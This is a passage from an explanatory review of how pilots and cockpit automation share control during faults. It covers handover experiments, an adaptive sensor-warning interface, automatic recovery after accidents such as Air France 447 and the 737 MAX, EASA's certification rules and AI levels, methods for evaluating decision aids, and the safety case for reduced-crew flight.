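capacity for manoeuvre = RMS of the smallest c(t), from t_a to T / desired reserve

The root mean square (RMS) is a kind of average found by squaring the values, taking their mean and then taking the square root. The desired reserve is a fraction δ of the control limit, and δ was a quarter in the tests.

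The experiment tested two ways of dividing the work. In the first, a simple autopilot flies until a fault occurs, and the pilot then takes over completely. The signal to take over comes when the reserve's smoothed rate of change is at least three standard deviations from its average in normal flight. In the experiment, a computer detected this and played a sound, so the participants did not have to watch the reserve themselves.

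The fifteen participants were mostly students, but one was an airline pilot with 2,600 flying hours. They used a joystick to try to keep a ball inside a moving circle on a laptop screen. A sudden fault made the simulated aircraft slower to respond. Each person took over after signals given at three different delays.

| Signal to take over | Average tracking error | Jump in error after the fault |
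|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 354 | 82 |
| After 1.1 seconds, based on the reserve | 348 | 26 |
| After 5.5 seconds | 383 | 216 |
| Never (autopilot alone) | 478 | not reported |

Handing over on the reserve-based signal cut tracking error by 27% compared with leaving the autopilot in control. It was no better than an immediate handover on that measure, but the transition was smoother. Eraslan and colleagues conclude that pilots need not take over the instant a fault appears. The late handover looks especially rough partly because the researchers measured the jump over the ten seconds after the fault. Participants took control 6.6 seconds into that period, so the failing autopilot was flying for most of it.

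The reserve scores from this test are hard to interpret. With the published settings, the formula can't give more than about 1.33, but the reported scores run from 6.8 to 8.9, so they must be on some other scale. The autopilot alone had the highest score and the worst tracking, because it wasn't using the controls enough to correct the error. So a large reserve is a good sign only if the aircraft is also going where it should. In a test with a milder fault and only three participants, no signal gave a clearly smoother transition.

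The participants reacted to the sound in about one second, but they were holding a joystick and waiting for it, and they had no fault to diagnose. Air France 447's crew needed much more than a second to understand what had happened, so a signal that comes when the reserve is already shrinking may be too late for a real crew.

In the second arrangement, the autopilot keeps flying and the pilot supervises. The pilot enters a number, μ, that sets how strongly the autopilot should protect its reserve. A higher μ keeps the controls further from their limits, but the aircraft follows its planned path less closely. When the autopilot's demand passes the edge of a buffer zone near the limit, the software reduces it:

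command = (demand + μ × buffer edge) / (1 + μ)

Suppose the elevator limit is 20 degrees, the buffer starts at 15 and the autopilot demands 19. With μ at 1, the command is (19 + 15) / 2, or 17 degrees, which leaves a reserve of 0.15. With μ at 3, it is (19 + 45) / 4, or 16 degrees, and the reserve is 0.2.

The pilot can also estimate how much less effective the fault has made the controls. The autopilot uses this estimate to adjust how it flies.

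Ten people from the first test supervised a simulated F-16 through two faults, which left its controls with 20% and then 15% of their normal effect. They chose μ with the joystick's throttle lever. Without the severity estimate, the capacity for manoeuvre was 1.16, compared with 0.81 to 0.92 for three autopilots working alone. The aircraft also followed its commands more closely than it did under those autopilots, and adding the estimate improved this further.

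This is a more promising division of work than a sudden handover, because the pilot never has to take over flying mid-failure. But we can learn little about human judgement from the test, because the computer supplied the severity estimates and the researchers had taught participants the best μ for each single fault. Software might be able to choose μ just as well. The experiment doesn't show what the human added, because the only autopilot that used μ on its own had it fixed at 50, while participants could choose values from 1 to 20.

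### An interface that learns when to warn

A pilot can only supervise a system well if it shows which of its data are doubtful. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface designed to do this for small aircraft flying over cities. Tall buildings can disturb GPS signals there, so the software compares the GPS position with one from lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and another from an inertial unit, which tracks the aircraft's movements.

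The pilot sees all three positions on a map, with a warning beside any sensor that seems unreliable. The interface shows how far the positions disagree in everyday terms, such as within a building, a block or across town. These terms are easier to act on than an error score alone, because a pilot about to land can see at once that a block is too far.

The software never warns about errors in the normal range and always warns about those large enough to threaten safety. At two levels in between, it learns whether the pilot wants a warning, separately for each sensor. If the pilot accepts a warning, the software receives a reward of +1 and becomes more likely to repeat it; if the pilot rejects it, the reward is −1 and a repeat becomes less likely. A bar on the display shows in red or green whether the software has learned to warn at each level, so the pilot can see that a missing warning may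 reflect an earlier choice.

If the pilot doesn't respond within five seconds and the error is in the safety range, the software switches to a more reliable sensor. The designers had used formal verification, a mathematical check of a system's rules, to see what happens if a pilot doesn't respond. They found a case in which the aircraft kept using a bad sensor although a good one was available. Switching automatically gives a busy pilot some protection against this.

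The researchers also trained the software and ran it in the X-Plane flight simulator. It learned to match the preferences they had set, and it could switch sensors without help. But the tests used a script in place of a human pilot. The script always answered according to its preferences, whereas a real pilot may reject a correct warning just to clear the screen during an approach, and the software would then learn to hide that warning on later flights. One of the preferences was to be warned about a small GPS error but not a larger one, which few real pilots would choose. The study therefore shows that the software can learn set preferences, but not that it would make pilots safer.

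### Automatic recovery and pilot authority

Automatic recovery is most justified when pilots have too little time to respond. A computer could lower the nose at once in a stall, which most of the surprised pilots in Landman and colleagues' experiment failed to do. Automation can also help when pilots are able to fly but have too much else to do, as when the crew over Colorado let it make an emergency landing.

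But automatic recovery needs reliable evidence of what is wrong. MCAS was designed to lower the nose automatically, and it did so when the aircraft was not close to a stall. On Air France 447, the computers rejected the speed readings during the stall, so an automatic recovery that depended on those readings might have stopped partway.

The case for giving control to the pilots is stronger when the sensors conflict or the designers did not foresee the failure. Pilots can look outside, compare the instruments with what they feel and ask a controller for the aircraft's altitude, as the Lion Air first officer did. They are also better able to make choices that depend on more than the state of the aircraft, such as whether to land at once or burn off fuel first. As long as the law holds the captain responsible for the flight, the captain needs the means to control it.

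Pilots can have this authority without being able to use it. The Lion Air crew could have stopped MCAS with two switches, but they didn't know the system existed. Pilots can also use their authority badly. In 2014, an AirAsia A320 had four warnings about its rudder limiter in one flight. The approved reset hadn't fixed the problem, so the captain used a circuit breaker to reset two flight computers, apparently because he had seen maintenance staff do something similar on the ground. This left the crew flying by hand with fewer protections, and the aircraft stalled and crashed. An automatic system that blocked the reset would have saved the aircraft, but a crew with a different fault might need that reset.

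Because either the crew or the machine can be wrong, a reasonable compromise is to let the machine act first within narrow limits. It could make one small correction, show the crew what it did and why, and let them override it with an ordinary movement of the controls. The redesigned MCAS comes close to this. The machine should need stronger evidence before making a large, irreversible correction on its own.

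A similar compromise might have helped Air France 447. The airspeed on the left display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and a temporary mode that kept the wings level and held the nose steady might have got the aircraft through that period. The engines were running at 84% when level flight needed 95%, because the crew had chosen a lower speed just before the failure and the automation was still slowing the aircraft. The mode would therefore have needed to set a safe thrust for that weight and altitude, which engineers could calculate in advance, rather than keep the existing thrust.

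### Brittle crews and opaque failures

Leaving unforeseen failures to pilots makes sense only if pilots can handle them, and Mohrmann argues that many crews no longer can. He calls the combination of crew and automation brittle because it performs very well in situations that designers and trainers have prepared for but can fail completely outside them. He attributes this to reliable aircraft and strict procedures, which give pilots little practice in working out what is happening when no checklist fits.

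He describes two ways a failure can be opaque. In one, the problem is known but the crew has lost the knowledge or flexibility to recognise it. In the other, the system is so complex that even a well-prepared crew would struggle. He places the 737 MAX accidents in the second group, and thinks Air France 447 may belong in the first because Airbus had warned airlines about lost airspeed a year earlier. The distinction is useful because better training may be enough for a known failure, but an aircraft whose workings are hidden from the crew also needs a better design.

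Mohrmann's proposal, which he calls Airmanship 2.0, is that crews should start by assuming they don't fully understand a failure, the reverse of the usual starting point, and move to a standard procedure once they recognise the failure. They should also learn to recover their composure and to treat their picture of the aircraft as possibly wrong. He would keep checklists but have pilots use them partly as tests, because crews learn something about the fault when a step doesn't have the expected effect.

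His main example of success is Qantas Flight 32, whose crew set aside the list of alerts and figured out what still worked. They faced 53 fault messages, while difficult training exercises may include only two or three. But unlike most crews, they had hours to spare and three extra experienced pilots on board.

Mohrmann applies the idea to past accidents and does not test it with pilots. He admits that people tend to praise improvisation when it works and call it an error when it doesn't. He considers the AirAsia captain's reset an example of adapting without first working out the risks. That is fair, though the captain may have believed he understood them.

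The best evidence in favour is Landman and colleagues' experiment on varied and unpredictable training. Ranaudo reports that in the final test, pilots had to land with unreliable engines and a weakened rudder. Nine of the ten who had trained with variety and surprise landed successfully, compared with two of the ten who had known what to expect during training. If the training made no difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would occur by chance about three times in a thousand. Practice with surprises can apparently teach pilots to adapt to a failure they haven't seen before.

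The evidence on stopping to recover composure is less favourable, because the COOL routine improved pilots' decisions but worsened their immediate handling. Air France 447 was climbing steeply within seconds of the handover, so its crew needed to lower the nose before doing anything else. A crew can follow Mohrmann's advice safely only once the aircraft is stable, which is a good reason for the automation to keep flying as long as it can.

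## Design requirements and how they are tested

A manufacturer that wants its autopilot to keep flying through a fault, or its display to show what comes next, must convince a regulator that ordinary crews can use the equipment safely. In Europe, the main rule on this is CS 25.1302, which EASA added to its specifications for large aeroplanes in 2007. EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* gives the text of the rule and guidance on how to comply. The US Federal Aviation Administration adopted a very similar rule, 14 CFR 25.1302, in 2013.

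Under the European rule, equipment must give crews the controls and information their tasks require, in a clear form and within reach when the task is urgent. It must show crews the effects of their actions where safety depends on knowing those effects. Its behaviour must be predictable, and crews must be able to intervene. "To the extent practicable", it must also let them manage the errors that designers can reasonably expect.

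Self-monitoring has become the most explicitly required of the three conditions for a good decision. A design can comply by helping the crew notice an error or recover from it, by making the error's effects obvious while the aircraft stays safe, or by discouraging or blocking the error. EASA prefers these roughly in that order and warns against overdoing the last. For instance, too many guards on an engine's shut-off switch might prevent a crew from stopping the engine in time.

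The rule requires equipment to help a crew anticipate what the equipment itself will do, but not to help them foresee outside events, such as their alternate airport filling up. Displays for automated systems should show what the system is doing, what it is trying to achieve and what it will do next, as NASA's green line does.

The rule refers to time only in general terms such as "timely" and "urgency". This is reasonable because the rule covers everything from radio panels to autopilots, but someone still has to decide how many seconds to allow for a pilot's response, and the three seconds assumed for the 737 MAX were far too few.

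The rule excludes errors of hand-flying skill and covers only installed equipment, so a diversion app on a portable tablet would come under the rules for airlines instead. EASA also doesn't think manufacturers should have to install digital messaging to prevent misunderstood clearances, although many of the mistakes in Alexander's reports began with one.

### What counts as evidence

An applicant starts by stating what each piece of equipment is for and what the crew will do with it. EASA considers "enhance situation awareness" too vague a purpose, because many different displays could do that. The applicant then assesses how new and complex each feature is and how closely it is tied to other systems. A window identical to one on an approved aircraft may need only a statement of similarity, while a new way of managing displays needs simulated flights.

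EASA distinguishes evaluations from tests. The applicant runs an evaluation, usually without the agency present, and can use equipment that differs from the final product. In a test, the equipment must match the approved design and the agency attends.

EASA sets no permitted error rate for simulator evaluations. It holds that setting one isn't feasible, and that nobody has a validated method for predicting how often crews will make errors. Errors may result from a flawed design, but also from scenarios that were too hard or training that was too short, and an evaluation without errors may mean the scenarios were too easy. This caution is fair, but it makes it easy for a manufacturer to explain away a bad result. Applicants should state their assumptions before the evaluation, which makes that a little harder.

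### Europe's levels of AI

EASA is preparing further requirements for systems that use AI. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes four levels.

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision |
| 1 | Supports a person's information gathering, analysis or decisions |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight |
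| 3 | Operates with little or no human involvement in real time |

Kirwan's preprint on human-AI teaming explains the two parts of Level 2 using EASA's definitions. At Level 2A, the system helps a person reach their own goal, and the division of tasks is fixed in advance. At Level 2B, the person and the system work towards a shared goal, share their picture of the situation and can reassign tasks as they work. For example, a system that enters a new route on command would be at 2A, while one that detects that a pilot is overloaded and negotiates to take over some tasks would be at 2B.

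An AI that recommends a diversion airport would be at Level 1. But the tool that recommended Hanover used no machine learning, so a regulator that checks only AI products for over-reliance could miss similar cases.

EASA's human-factors objectives cover the person's role, including training, responsibility, alerts, the ability to override the system and recovery when it fails. The agency says that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests that authorities ask whether the human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions, and how an operator would detect misuse or declining performance once the system is in service.

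These objectives are not yet binding rules.

| Date | Document | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Concept paper, Issue 2, on Levels 1 and 2 | Published guidance |
| 10 November 2025 | Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on trustworthy AI | Proposal, with comments closed |
| 3 June 2026 | Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, which adds Level 3 | Draft, with comments closed |

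The November proposal responds to the EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. It contains general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics at Levels 1 and 2. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments closed in March and that EASA had not published its responses as of 10 September. A second proposal will adapt the framework to individual areas of aviation. The June draft was open for comment until 12 August, and EASA (2026) describes it as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap.

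Developers are already building cockpit decision aids. Ryan reports that FOR-DEC AI, which helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty, was one of ten finalists in a competition EASA held in September. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, says that the pilot remains the decision-maker. That alone does not prevent errors, since the pilots who overlooked the traffic at Hanover were also the decision-makers.

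### Two methods for designers

*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, 2025) gives designers 165 requirements, many more than a regulator would. (The published breakdown adds up to 167.) They fall into eight areas, from involving users in the design to preparing the organisation, and 51 of them also appear in EASA's guidance. The largest area, with 44 requirements, is sense-making, which covers what is happening, what will happen next and why the AI has reached its assessment.

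Anticipation is therefore well represented. The 13 requirements on errors and failures are mainly about catching the AI's mistakes, whereas CS 25.1302 focuses on the crew's. None of the eight areas is specifically about time.

Kirwan tried the list on three prototypes, typically spending a day with each design team. One prototype directs a startled single pilot to the instruments that matter, and its review raised 27 issues, including whether the guidance might interfere with other alerts. The teams found the exercise useful, so the list evidently prompts good questions. However, nobody has tested whether products designed with it lead to better decisions.

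Kirwan excludes large language models, saying that the AI Act rules them out for safety-critical systems. This overstates the law, which sets requirements for high-risk systems but does not ban large language models from them.

*Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), from the European project SafeTeam, describes a method for engineers with little or no training in human factors. The method is meant to deliver 80% of the results at 20% of the cost. The engineers first break the existing job into tasks and subtasks. They then divide these between the person and the machine, and look for problems that the division could create.

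For a diversion, the subtasks might include checking the weather, comparing runways and asking whether an airport has room. If the engineers automate the first two, they should notice in the method's last phase that a pilot who sees a finished ranking of airports may no longer think to ask about room. They could then add a traffic feed or an on-screen reminder to call. SafeTeam cautions that the method can't ensure safety by itself and mainly suits changes to existing systems.

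### Turning a requirement into a test

"Predictable" and "timely" are too vague to test. A test needs a situation, something observable and a limit. The statements below are illustrations that EASA has not adopted.

| Condition | Requirement | Testable statement |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | Displays show what the automation will do next | One minute before an automatic mode change, the pilots can name the next mode and say whether the aircraft will meet its next altitude limit |
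| Time margin | Crews can act in a timely manner | After an unannounced failure that leaves 60 seconds, the crew responds and confirms the effect within that time |
| Self-monitoring | Crews can manage their errors | After a wrong altitude entry, the crew notices and corrects it before the aircraft passes the cleared altitude |

The manufacturer must also decide what share of crews has to succeed. If it wants at least 90%, ten successes out of ten are weak evidence, because a design that worked for only 75% of crews would produce that result in about one of every 18 such tests (0.75¹⁰ = 0.056). To be 95% confident of reaching 90%, the manufacturer needs 29 crews without a failure, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05, or 46 crews in total if one fails. DLR's test of a diversion tool used seven crews, too few to meet this standard even if all of them succeeded.

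### Running the evaluation

Roth, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making*, advise the US Army on testing aids for helicopter pilots. They recommend that evaluators first decide what question the evaluation should answer, then design the study, write the scenarios and choose the measures. At each step, evaluators should consider the known limits of both the technology and the people.

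Researchers could test a diversion aid by measuring whether crews choose better airports with it, even when its advice is wrong. One group of crews should fly with the aid, a second with the present cockpit, and a third with the same information as the aid provides but without the advice. Without the third group, nobody can tell whether any benefit came from the advice or from having the data in one place.

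The scenarios should include difficult and unusual cases as well as routine ones. Evaluators could identify how advice might go wrong by using the method in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025). They would map each point where a person and a machine exchange information, list what could fail there and trace the consequences.

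Larwood and colleagues demonstrate it on an imaginary aid that helps controllers decide the order of landings. They based the example on the 787 that ran low on fuel near Birmingham, where a busy controller missed a chance to land it earlier. The aid's proposed order might keep changing, or take too long to understand. A controller who repeatedly has either problem may ignore the aid, or follow it without understanding it.

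For a diversion aid, this suggests at least three bad scenarios. In one, the aid confidently recommends an airport based on old data. In another, its first choice switches between two airports as the wind rises and falls by a knot. In the third, the advice is sound, but the explanation is too long for the crew to read in time. Most of the advice a crew sees during testing should still be right, because pilots who get a bad recommendation in every scenario will quickly learn to distrust the aid.

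Roth and colleagues recommend combining measures of outcome and process with participants' own assessments and physiological data. The outcome here is the airport and the fuel left on landing. The process includes which options the crew discussed, what information they checked and what made them change their minds. Without process measures, evaluators can't tell good judgement from luck, and luck helped two pilots in the diversion experiment.

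To measure the time margin, evaluators time each step of the crew's response, from noticing the failure to confirming the effect. They should report the slowest times as well as the average. Suppose ten crews have 60 seconds to respond and take 25, 28, 30, 31, 33, 35, 38, 42, 50 and 72 seconds. The average margin is 21.6 seconds, but one crew finishes 12 seconds too late.

Error detection and recovery need separate scores:

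share of errors managed = share noticed × share of those corrected in time

Crews that notice 80% of their errors and correct 75% of those in time manage 60% of them, the same share as crews that notice only 60% but correct them all. Designers should make correction easier for the first group and errors more visible for the second. To be sure that some errors occur, evaluators can plant them, for example by asking one pilot to enter a wrong altitude without telling the other. But evaluators learn little from a planted slip about how crews handle errors caused by mistaken beliefs, so they should also count the errors that crews make on their own.

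Workload ratings and heart rate can show how hard the crew is working. A small extra task, such as answering a radio call, helps show how much spare capacity they have. Given the AdaptiveCoPilot results, evaluators should interpret these measures only alongside performance.

### What a simulator session misses

Rare faults are the hardest to study. If an aid gives bad advice on one flight in 1,000, evaluators would have to simulate about 3,000 flights for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They have to plant the bad advice instead, as in the icing experiment. Pilots then encounter it more often than they would in service, so a simulator may underestimate over-reliance.

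Habits take time to form. Kirwan suggests simulations lasting months, because researchers can't yet predict when people working with AI will become complacent. Few pilots could be spared for that long, so researchers will learn much about complacency only after the system enters service. Kirwan considers the first six to twelve months of operation critical for monitoring an AI system that keeps learning.

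A trial of one tool can also miss conflicts with the rest of the cockpit. On Flight 1549, the ground alerts worked as designed but blocked the low-speed warning. EASA requires applicants to show that equipment works alongside other equipment, and notes that trials of single parts become less useful as flight decks become more integrated.

Simulator crews also have no passengers to rebook and no airline waiting for the aircraft. A trial would have to recreate that pressure to test whether a fuel display could have stopped the captain who continued towards Vienna.

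### Flying with one pilot fewer

Reduced-crew operation is the hardest case for any of these tests. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone during cruise while the other rested. In single-pilot operations, one pilot would fly the whole flight alone.

Airbus and Dassault have promoted the first idea. Very long flights now carry three or four pilots so they can take turns resting. If one pilot could look after the aircraft in cruise, two might be enough, which would save money and make crews easier to schedule. Supporters point out that cruise is usually quiet and that new automation could monitor both the aircraft and the pilot.

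EASA commissioned a study of both ideas, led by the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR. It concluded in 2025 that extended minimum-crew operations in current cockpits could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as flying with two pilots. The risks it identified included incapacitation, fatigue, grogginess after waking, toilet breaks and the loss of cross-checking. EASA has since prioritised studying whether "smart cockpit" technology can make two-pilot flights safer.

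The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, opposes reduced crews in a campaign called "One Means None". It argues that a second pilot shares the work, catches errors and takes over if the first falls ill, and that the main motive for the change is cost. Pilots and airlines both have a financial interest in the outcome, but the argument about errors has independent support. In Alexander's study, the other pilot noticed 44% of the reported errors that crews caught themselves.

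Suppose each pilot misses 30% of a certain kind of error. If they miss errors independently, both miss only 9%, so a lone pilot would let through more than three times as many. To match two pilots, a machine would have to catch 70% of the errors the lone pilot misses. In practice, two pilots who heard the same garbled clearance may both get it wrong, so the second pilot catches somewhat fewer errors than this calculation suggests.

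With digital clearances, a machine could plausibly catch errors in altitude entries. It would have more trouble with a misread forecast or a poor choice of alternate, because it often can't determine the crew's intentions. EASA says today's alerting systems have the same limitation, and that detecting such errors often depends on the crew's own scanning.

Extended minimum-crew operations, which leave one pilot at the controls while the other rests, also leave less time to deal with a failure. On Air France 447, the resting captain took 97 seconds to return, but two other pilots were already at the controls. A pilot woken from deep sleep may need several minutes to think clearly, so a fair test would have to let the second pilot fall asleep before the failure. The automatic landing in Colorado shows that a machine can fly the aircraft in the meantime, but two healthy pilots were watching it.

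Current rules require that either pilot can operate the necessary controls if the other is incapacitated. They treat incapacitation as an emergency, so compliance doesn't show that routine flight with one pilot is safe enough.

Proving in a simulator that a lone pilot with new equipment is as safe as a two-pilot crew would take a very large trial. If two-pilot crews fail to manage a certain error 9% of the time, a manufacturer might want to show that the lone pilot's failure rate is no more than five percentage points higher. The manufacturer would need to test about 400 two-pilot crews and 400 lone pilots on that one error to have an 80% chance of showing this if the two are equally safe. Fitting the equipment to two-pilot aircraft first would let airlines collect evidence on ordinary flights, with the second pilot still there to catch errors the equipment misses.
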